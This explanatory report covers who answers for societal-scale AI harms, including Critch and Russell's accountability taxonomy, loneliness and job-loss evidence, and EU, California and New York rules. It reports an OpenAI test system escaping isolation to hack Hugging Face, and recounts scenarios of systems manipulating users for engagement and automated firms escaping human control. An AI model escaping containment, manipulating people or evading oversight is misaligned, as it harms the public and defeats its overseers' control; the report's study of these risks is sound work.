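# Who should answer for AI's costs to society

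## What is a societal-scale harm, and what does answering for it mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems include chatbots and "agents", programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Some of the harms they do fall on one person, as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, and courts have long experience with injuries of that kind. Others fall on society at large: people lose trust in what they read, workers lose jobs, users come to depend on chatbots, and automated systems from different companies disrupt one another. Many people and firms usually contribute to these wider harms, and each victim's loss may be small. Researchers, courts and legislators disagree about whether the companies that build, supply and use AI should answer for them.

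*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI by two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley (Critch and Russell, 2023), distinguishes harms to individuals from harms to an entire society, which it calls *societal-scale harms*. It compares this distinction with a 2022 draft framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which listed harm to individuals, "societal harm", and harm to a system, such as the financial system or the global supply chain. The 2010 "flash crash" is an example of harm to a system. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and, by Critch and Russell's account, wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

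Critch and Russell also count harm to individuals and groups as societal-scale once it is "sufficiently widespread", though they set no numerical threshold. A societal-scale harm is therefore harm to a whole society or a system it depends on, or very widespread harm to individuals or groups.

Widespread harm can be hard to notice. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Nobody can detect the lead in a single meal, but small doses build up and can damage a population's mental health, which can in turn damage the institutions that need mentally healthy people to run them. A *diffuse harm* is a societal-scale harm made of many small losses or many small contributions, so that no single loss or contributor stands out. Some societal-scale harms are not diffuse. An attack that cut off a country's electricity, for example, would have an identifiable attacker and obvious victims.

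Costs of this slower sort now appear in official assessments too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts guided, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put effects on the labour market and on human autonomy under the last heading. (The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a separate legal meaning.)

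### Who causes the harm and who bears it

The size of a harm says little about who should pay for it. The number of parties that produced it matters more.

Sometimes one organisation endangers many people. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an AI system OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet.

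A few firms supply AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends, and a very large number of people may each be harmed slightly. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so it seems unlikely that most young people have replaced their friends with AI.

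The link with loneliness is a correlation, as Gallup's researchers made clear. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may change people's social lives, or some other circumstance may explain both. One hint about other circumstances is that young people with none of the kinds of friendship Gallup measured were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers controlled for country, age, gender and relations with parents.

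An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (regression coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they went back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot.

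Because participants were randomly assigned to abstain for longer or shorter periods, the direction of cause is much clearer here than in the Gallup data. They did know how long they had to abstain, which could have influenced their answers. And 84.4% of them used AI mostly for productivity, so the result is evidence about ordinary assistants and only indirectly about companions. If the result holds up, it is a good example of a diffuse harm, because few people who felt slightly lonelier for a month would trace it to a chatbot that had helped them with a spreadsheet.

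The same product can also draw complaints about much more concentrated harms. Boone reported that at least eight US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and coaches people to kill themselves. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would continue to improve the model. A court can investigate a particular death much more easily than a small rise in average loneliness, even if the total loss from that rise is large.

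The decline in call-centre work has many contributors and many victims. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of Revelio's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to follow the same trend as other white-collar jobs, but since ChatGPT's launch they have stalled or declined while other white-collar jobs have kept growing.

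Few of the workers who change jobs in those middle-income countries benefit from the move. Revelio found that 10.8% of them reach fields such as technical support or software, where the median raise is between 7% and 13%. Half move sideways into sales, clerical work or a different customer-service job, and most of those take a pay cut.

The comparison with other office jobs is the best evidence that AI had a part in this, since a general slump would have hit those jobs too, but it is not proof. Operators are cutting costs in several ways. TP, a global call-centre company, is seeking €150 million to €170 million in annual savings from a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts. The fall has also not reached every country. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan noted that contact centres and related business services in the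 Philippines added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. He cautioned that firms can cut some posts while adding others, and that they might have hired more without automation. US proposals to keep call-centre jobs at home could also discourage hiring abroad, whatever AI does.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, goes further and credits AI with the Philippine growth. According to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Slok argues that AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies buy more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. The mechanism is plausible, but Slok's evidence is only that jobs grew while AI spread. That doesn't show AI caused the growth, just as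 Revelio's figures don't show that it caused a decline. Both sets of figures could be right if work is moving to the Philippines from richer countries while the world total shrinks.

If AI does explain part of the global fall, the companies that trained the models contributed to it, and so did the firms that built customer-service software on them, the operators that installed that software, and the banks and airlines that wanted cheaper support. Each may have made an ordinary business decision that changed very little on its own.

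### The chain from developer to public

These parties form a chain. A *developer* trains a model or builds an AI system. A *provider* supplies one under its own name. One company often does both, and "provider" commonly covers either role. Critch and Russell use the word "creators". A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to customers. The *user* is the person who gives it a question or a task. The *affected public* is everyone else who feels the results.

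The chain can be long in a call centre. An AI company trains a model, a software firm sells a support agent built on it, a bank installs the agent, and a customer asks it about a lost card. The affected public includes a clerk in Manila whose contract the bank no longer needs. In the Hugging Face break-in, the chain was very short because OpenAI was running its own models for its own purposes.

The clerk was not a party to the sale of the software, so economists would call a cost that falls on the clerk an *externality*, which is a cost or benefit to people outside the transaction that produced it. Smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing, but neither the factory nor its customers pay for the laundry, so neither has a financial reason to want less smoke. The California Attorney General makes this kind of argument against OpenAI, saying that governments, businesses and the public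 should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. For example, a hospital that buys extra network security against stray AI agents bears an expense that does not appear in any AI company's accounts.

The other two cases fit the idea less well. A teenager with an AI companion chose the product and is therefore a party to the transaction, so any loneliness that follows is not an externality in the plain sense. The friend who now hears from that teenager less often is outside the transaction. The Manila clerk's lost wages are also a cost to an outsider, but economists usually treat losses through wages and prices differently from harms like smoke, because the bank's customers or shareholders gain much of what the clerk loses. The case for compensation then rests more on fairness than on the claim that society as a whole is worse off.

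### Four senses of "responsible"

People who say a company should answer for a harm may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability, and the responsibility that comes with a role.

*Causal responsibility* means that someone's conduct was a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the sole or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test called NESS, for "Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set". Under this test, an act was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act.

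The test matters most where no single act made the difference. Suppose a call centre must close if any two of its three large clients switch to chatbots, and all three switch. Client A can correctly say that the centre would have closed anyway, because B and C had left. But A's switch still counts as a cause under NESS. A and B together were enough to close the centre, and B alone was not, so A's switch was a necessary element of a sufficient set. By the same reasoning, B and C were also causes, and so was whoever supplied the chatbots, if the clients could not have switched without them. NESS is therefore good at identifying contributors, but it does not rank them or determine how much each should pay.

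*Moral responsibility*, or blame in everyday speech, requires more than having caused a harm. People must normally have had some control over what happened and some knowledge of what they were doing. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot deserve blame, since it cannot choose to act otherwise. Companies can make such choices through the people who run them.

*Legal liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it. It can exist without blame, because some laws make a party pay even if no one proves it was careless. Porter and colleagues hold that both blame and liability require causal responsibility.

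*Role-responsibility* is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. It does not depend on having caused the problem, so a fire brigade must put out fires it did not start. A duty to prevent or repair harm is a role-responsibility. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty should be clear, achievable, and compatible with the holder's other duties. By that standard, "prevent loneliness" would be a poor duty to give a chatbot company, but "measure how heavy use affects loneliness and publish the results" could be a reasonable one.

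*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to others and to bear consequences for it, such as blame, a court order to pay, or the loss of a licence. Critch and Russell built their taxonomy around this idea.

Who answers for the Manila clerk's lost job depends on which of the four senses is meant. The model's developer, the software firm, the bank and the call-centre operator all helped cause the loss. Perhaps none of them deserves blame, unless, say, the operator had assured its staff that their jobs were safe. The operator, as the employer, may be the only one legally liable, for whatever severance pay the contract or labour law requires. As for repair, Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, wants government agencies and the industry association to work out which skills employers need, with public support for training in them. He also wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships.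 None of these parties needs to have built the model. Anyone who wants AI providers to fund the training has to argue for a new duty, because helping to cause the loss does not by itself create one.

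## How do Critch and Russell sort these harms by who is accountable?

Critch and Russell classify a societal-scale harm by asking up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology behind it. The first "no" determines the type of harm. In a forum post announcing their paper, Critch called this decision tree its most important figure.

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
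|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

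The table's design comes from fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system could fail. An engineer writes the failure at the root of the tree and tests one condition at each branch, such as whether a pump is working or how hot the room is. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the end points together cover every case. The table uses yes-or-no questions, whose answers always cover all the possibilities, so every societal-scale harm from AI must belong somewhere in it.

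Critch and Russell think a taxonomy of harms is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be exhaustive but teach us nothing. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work.

The tree is exhaustive partly because "diffusion of responsibility" covers any harm the other types miss. Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the rest of the list is incomplete. The first question also requires someone to judge who, if anyone, is "primarily accountable", so a court or a legislature cannot use the tree to decide who ought to answer for a harm. It is more useful for choosing a remedy once people roughly agree on who made what.

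### When no one is primarily accountable

The 2010 flash crash is a real example of diffused responsibility, because no company had built the interaction between the trading programs. Critch and Russell warn that people may not always be able to reverse such damage as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

Their longer example, the Production Web, is a fictional story in which competing software companies sell "management assistants" based on a newly published algorithm. Managers discover the software can do nearly all of their work, and other versions replace engineers and even some chief executives. At first, goods get cheaper, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that insist on keeping human workers cannot match their automated competitors' prices and go out of business.

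Eventually a group of automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, so they no longer depend on people as workers or customers. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people rely on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.

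In the story, competition pushes each company to automate so that it can act faster. It also gives automated companies a reason to trade with each other, because those deals close sooner. A manager who saw the danger and refused to automate would have lost the company without changing the outcome. The story illustrates how such a process could work, but Critch and Russell do not estimate how likely it is.

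Since no single company could prevent this kind of harm, or perhaps even notice it, Critch and Russell look to public institutions for a solution. They want regulators to classify and test algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with food and medicines. Companies might also have to file auditable reports on their computing use, as they already do on their finances. One or more institutions would monitor how automated systems interact across the world and assess whether people could still shut them down. A new technical discipline, combining fields such as control theory, economics and law, would supply the methods. These measures are meant to prevent harm and would not compensate people who are harmed anyway.

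The idea that a situation can be dangerous even when no one is malicious or makes a mistake is older than the taxonomy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents because both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a user acts maliciously or a system misbehaves. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into hasty, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, contributing to the war even though the trains worked as intended.

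Better behaviour by one person could greatly reduce the chance of harm from misuse or an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that it would hardly change the risk in many structural cases. They compare these cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Job losses are one of their examples, since AI can make replacing workers with machines more attractive even if every system works properly and nobody misuses one.

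*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* equates this line of thought with Critch's own concept of a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends towards the same result whoever takes part. The Production Web is an example. But "structural" describes a way of looking at a harm, so it can apply even when one company is plainly accountable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. The car detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The car's creator was not diffuse, since Uber built and operated it, but these incentives still explain much of what went wrong.

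In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that calling a harm "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and do blame Boeing. Shah is probably right about how the word sounds, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not use it to excuse companies. They list legal liability and regulation among the ways a country can change the pressures on firms. If every car company must pay for its crashes, one that keeps automatic emergency braking switched on is at less of a disadvantage.

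### When the creators did not foresee the harm

A harm is "bigger than expected" when the creators did not think their technology would have much effect on society. In one story, a team builds the Indulging Advice Bot, a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. Users in a six-month trial like it and almost never regret using it, so the team releases a free version that works without an internet connection. More than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. Someone might ordinarily think about quitting a job and then forget it, but now their friends are thinking about it too, because the bot has given them the same advice. Whole groups of friends leave work or college together. The trial missed this effect because it did not recruit groups of friends.

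Critch and Russell expect professional standards to help prevent these harms, and they also suggest two technical remedies. One is to restrict a system's impact, so that an advice bot would avoid actions likely to affect something outside its job, such as the unemployment rate. The system could predict its effects from an internal model of the world, or learn them from a trusted outside source that measured them. They concede that this is difficult. Doctors and therapists need long training to learn what they should not influence, and as of 2023 nobody had applied these methods to language systems.

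The other remedy is *scope sensitivity*, meaning that a system should behave more cautiously when many copies of it are running. If a bot persuades one person to eat lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park becomes unbearable. Each copy would need a rough idea of how many others exist, which requires some communication between them. The Advice Bot was released to work offline, so its copies could not do this. Its makers would have had to change the release more than the model, by giving up the offline version or limiting its distribution.

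The story of the Cynical Email Helper illustrates harm that is "worse than expected", where the creators expect a large effect but think it will be a good one. A technology company with more than a billion users offers a tool that drafts replies to emails and privately explains each draft to the user. The tool counts a draft as a success if the user sends it. People send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might take offence at the truth, so the tool learns to give more such warnings. Over several years, many of its users become secretive, easily offended and distrustful of each other. The company had measured how much people used the tool but never asked how they felt about their email.

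A system that such training rewards for being used may learn to create problems that only it can solve, which Critch and Russell compare to racketeering. A partial remedy is to design the system around an *assistance game*, a mathematical setup in which the system's goal is to serve a person's preferences, but it has to learn them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would make that behaviour a less reliable guide to their preferences, so deception becomes a poor strategy. The approach can still fail if the designers specify the game wrongly, and in its simplest form it does not deal with technology that changes what people want. That is a serious gap for a product like the email helper, which changed how its users felt about their friends.

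People sometimes call the taxonomy stakeholder-based, but all five sorting questions are about creators. Users and the wider public come in only when Critch and Russell analyse *delegation*, the handing over of tasks to AI systems. They distinguish three arrangements:

- In *single/single* delegation, one person relies on one system, and the problem is to make the system serve that person.
- In *multi/single* delegation, several people with different interests depend on the same system. Any plan for making AI benefit society has to consider at least the system, its creators, its users and some representation of everyone else.
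- In *multi/multi* delegation, many people rely on many systems. Each system may do what its own users want and still undo the work of the others, so that everyone ends up worse off.

A bank's AI customer-service agent must satisfy both the bank and the customer who has lost a card. It could do this perfectly and still put the Manila clerk out of work. The clerk counts as a stakeholder in this analysis, but nothing about the clerk affects which of the six types the harm belongs to.

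### When the creators know about the harm or intend it

The story "Harmful A/B Testing" illustrates willful indifference, in which creators accept harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the version that performs better. A company called X-corp has automated this process, and its system learns to gain users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is profitable and it never seems a convenient time to change it. One of them finally gets an outside non-profit organisation to carry out an audit. The auditors cannot understand the testing system, which no rule requires to be intelligible, and they find no fault.

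Critch and Russell propose addressing this with industry standards that companies cannot ignore and continual examination of how interactive algorithms affect people. Technology companies with many users might have to keep records of their effects on users' well-being. Critch and Russell also call for research on AI systems that people can interpret, so that auditors can examine them and managers have less opportunity to ignore harm. This remedy comes closest to full accountability because X-corp would have to explain its conduct to someone outside the company.

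The last two types of harm are deliberate. Criminals might modify a delivery drone to carry explosives, for example. Critch and Russell suggest cryptographic methods that would make it harder to remove safeguards from released software. States may use AI in war or to oppress people. Here their suggestions are more tentative, and include AI tools to help countries negotiate and ways for countries to share control of powerful systems.

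### Companions and call centres as test cases

Suppose a company's AI companion makes users lonelier. Responsibility for creating it is not diffuse, because one company made it. A company with a very large number of users could hardly claim to have expected no major impact. If it sincerely believed the product would comfort people, the loneliness is "worse than expected".

Now suppose the company runs an experiment like the one in which people became less lonely after giving up AI assistants for two weeks, and finds a strong effect among its own users. If it carries on as before, any further loneliness looks like a case of willful indifference, even though only the company's knowledge has changed. Something similar happens at X-corp when employees find the problem and cannot get the company to act. Critch and Russell do not say whether to judge creators by what they expected when they released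 the product or by what they expected when the harm occurred. The later date seems right for a service the company can change every week, but it would be unfair to the makers of the Advice Bot, who could not recall a program that people had already downloaded.

Outsiders usually cannot see what creators expected, and a company's public statements may not help much. *Unmitigated* (2026) compared the AI risks that companies acknowledge with experts' ratings of how responsible those companies are for addressing them, and found no apparent relationship. When a company is silent about a risk, it may not have noticed the risk, which would point to "worse than expected", or it may have noticed and decided to say nothing, which would point to willful indifference. The company also may not have a single state of mind, since its engineers can know things that its directors do not.

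In US criminal cases, prosecutors can prove a defendant's state of mind with circumstantial evidence, as an article on the legal site Just Security explains. Sometimes they can also rely on *willful blindness*, where the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. This idea would be a useful addition to the tree because, without it, a company could stay out of the willful-indifference category by never studying its users, and companies that did study them would look worse.

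The same lost call-centre job can fall under two different types, depending on whether one classifies the whole industry or a single product. No single group created all the software that may have contributed to the worldwide fall in call-centre employment, so the fall as a whole belongs under diffusion of responsibility. But a firm that sells one customer-service agent is a unified creator, and it may well advertise the agent as a way to employ fewer people. If it does, it expected the job losses, and the tree puts them under willful indifference as long as they count as a substantial risk to society.

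"Indifference" may also be unfair to a seller who believes that cheaper service is worth the disruption. In the Production Web, the early job losses come while living standards are rising, and the catastrophe comes later. Anyone using the tree must first decide whether the clerk's loss is part of a societal-scale harm, and the five questions do not help with that.

The tree is weakest in how it treats deployers, because its first question is about who created the technology, while Critch and Russell describe diffused responsibility as covering its "creation or use". The difference matters in another of their stories, Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, in which scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of them cannot find work and turn to theft, and police using the same algorithm start to suspect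 more unemployed people. The resulting arrests make the predictions look right.

At the start of the story, the scientists could be a unified group of creators. Responsibility is diffuse mainly because so many employers and police forces use the algorithm. But the tree has no question about what those users knew, so an employer who understood that the predictions were self-fulfilling would be in the same category as one who didn't.

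One could repair this by asking the last four questions of each deployer separately. A bank that installs a customer-service agent can also expect harm, fail to expect it, or learn of it later. But that would not settle how to divide responsibility between the bank and the software firm. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of how accountability for AI breaks down, lists relationships between providers, deployers and users among the places where accountability is diluted. This is part of the wider problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people produced together.

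### Other ways to classify the same harms

Critch and Russell's taxonomy was partly a response to Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which classifies how AI systems become dangerous by timing and cause. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, through a deliberate act, a mistake, its surroundings, or changes it makes to itself. Critch and Russell object that this classification assumes a system's creators share one intention, which may not exist when many systems with different purposes interact.

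The objection is mostly fair. Yampolskiy noticed that groups of AI systems may be dangerous even when each one is safe, but he listed this among the dangers of self-improving systems. A flash crash caused by ordinary trading programs doesn't fit naturally in that category. He mentions technological unemployment only in passing, as a "mild type of danger".

Yampolskiy's older scheme has nevertheless had more influence on the best-known catalogue of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository*, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents in a database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. It classifies the causes of risks with an adapted version of Yampolskiy's grid, chosen because it was simple, comprehensive and highly cited. Critch and Russell's paper is one of the 74 documents but not one of the 20 most cited, and the 20th had 122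 citations in November 2025.

Slattery and colleagues also sort risks into 24 kinds of hazard and harm. They found four of these in Critch and Russell's paper: cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; competitive dynamics; governance failure; and AI that lacks capability or robustness. The median document covers eight. They recorded nothing from the paper under multi-agent risks, although the flash crash is a clear example. They also recorded nothing under overreliance on AI or declining employment, despite the Advice Bot and the Production Web.

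Part of the explanation is that a single reviewer coded each risk, kept close to the original wording and chose the one most relevant category. The repository, citing Critch and Russell, mentions addictive products under lack of capability or robustness, as a possible result of design oversights. That category is a poor fit for products that work so well that people cannot stop using them. It also leaves out what the makers expected, which was the point of the original classification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does describe Critch and Russell's paper as a taxonomy based on accountability and names all six types, but it says that the ways this literature categorises catastrophic risks seem fairly subjective.

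The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows several parties to be responsible for the same risk. It reports how responsible 272 experts judged different kinds of actor to be for addressing each of 24 risks. For most risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to the companies that supply computing infrastructure.

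These ratings are opinions about who should act. *Unmitigated* explains that the experts' definition of responsibility covered an actor's obligation to lead, its skills and resources, and how much it causes the harm. A regulator could therefore get a high rating for a risk it did nothing to create. This makes the ratings more useful for deciding who should work on a problem than who should pay for the damage.

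## Which risks must providers identify today, and which costs are left out?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI providers to look for certain dangers in their models, and several companies have written their own policies. These rules differ a good deal in which harms they cover. But under all of them, a provider that looks for the dangers, reports them and takes the precautions it promised has generally done its duty, even if the harm happens anyway.

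### The EU's broad definition and its short list

Under the EU AI Act, a *systemic risk* must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Its effects must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain (the businesses and users that depend on a model).

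The first part of the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, which narrows "society as a whole", a phrase that otherwise seems broad enough to include lost trust or lost work. If a fairly weak model can make its users lonelier, that harm may not qualify, however many people it affects. Job losses fit the definition better, since more capable models can do more kinds of work.

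The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about systemic risk. Every company that signs this part must assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
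- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Of these risks, manipulation is the closest to the slow social harms, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions people used to ask their friends, because the chatbot isn't strategically distorting anything.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list candidates, drawing on examples such as concentration of power and risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. They can gather evidence from incident databases, expert interviews, surveys and community consultations. Next they consider each risk's characteristics, such as whether it grows with the number of users or would be hard to reverse, and its possible causes. These causes include interactions with other AI systems,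 so signatories could identify a risk like the flash crash this way. Finally, they decide which candidates meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

Once a signatory has identified a risk, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model. On paper, these substantial obligations could apply to a risk to public mental health.

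In practice, harms that many companies contribute to could still be missed, because each company assesses the risks from its own model. If twenty companies each supplied a twentieth of the software that replaces call-centre workers, each could reasonably find its own contribution acceptable, and none would have to judge the total harm. Assessing interactions between models would not help much, since the twenty products may never interact.

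The independent experts who chaired the drafting prefer a narrow reading of the Act. In a statement published with the chapter, they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. That would focus the work on the newest dangers but make it harder to include loneliness.

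The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size could change a company's behaviour, but it does not compensate people for their losses.

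### Catastrophes in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers much less. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. A fall in a company's share value does not count as a loss of property.

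The harm must also come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

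The words "single incident" exclude damage that builds up through many separate events. If AI agents stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people in unrelated thefts, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single theft would come near it. The law does not define "single incident", so a court might treat the thefts as one incident if the same fault in one model caused them all.

An earlier draft would have fit the example better. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though with a threshold of 100 people. The final law lowers the threshold to 50 people but omits schemes and courses of conduct.

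Restoring those words would still leave lost jobs and loneliness outside the definition, even if these harms all happened at once. Software that answers a bank's customers, for example, is not building a weapon, committing a crime or escaping anyone's control.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, even if nobody has been hurt. Property damage must reach $1 billion, a thousand times that maximum, to count as a catastrophe.

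New York has adopted nearly the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She objected in an accompanying memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

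New York's amended law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the "single incident" condition. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. The law gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation, and a developer accused of causing harm can still argue that someone else was responsible.

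The New York law does make large developers share one public expense, the cost of running the state office that supervises them. This is similar to making a polluter pay, but the money covers inspectors' salaries rather than the damage the inspectors are trying to prevent.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the law and that registration for large developers had opened. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

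### The companies' own lists

Companies were writing safety frameworks before the new state laws required them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. The laws make these formerly voluntary promises enforceable for the largest developers, but each company still writes much of its own framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gradual loss of office jobs might be severe enough, but it would not be immediate, and retraining or income support could remedy at least some of it.

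The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It included harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control as well. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories that April, so the two companies disagreed about whether manipulation belonged in such a framework. Neither company had a category for lost jobs or loneliness.

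### What companies tell their investors

US securities law also requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about their *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In theory, these could include harm to the public, because a company that hurts people may later face lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

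*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents in which an AI system contributed to harm with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The incidents come from public databases and took place between January 2016 and September 2026. For 1,901 of them, a company had filed reports both before and after the harm.

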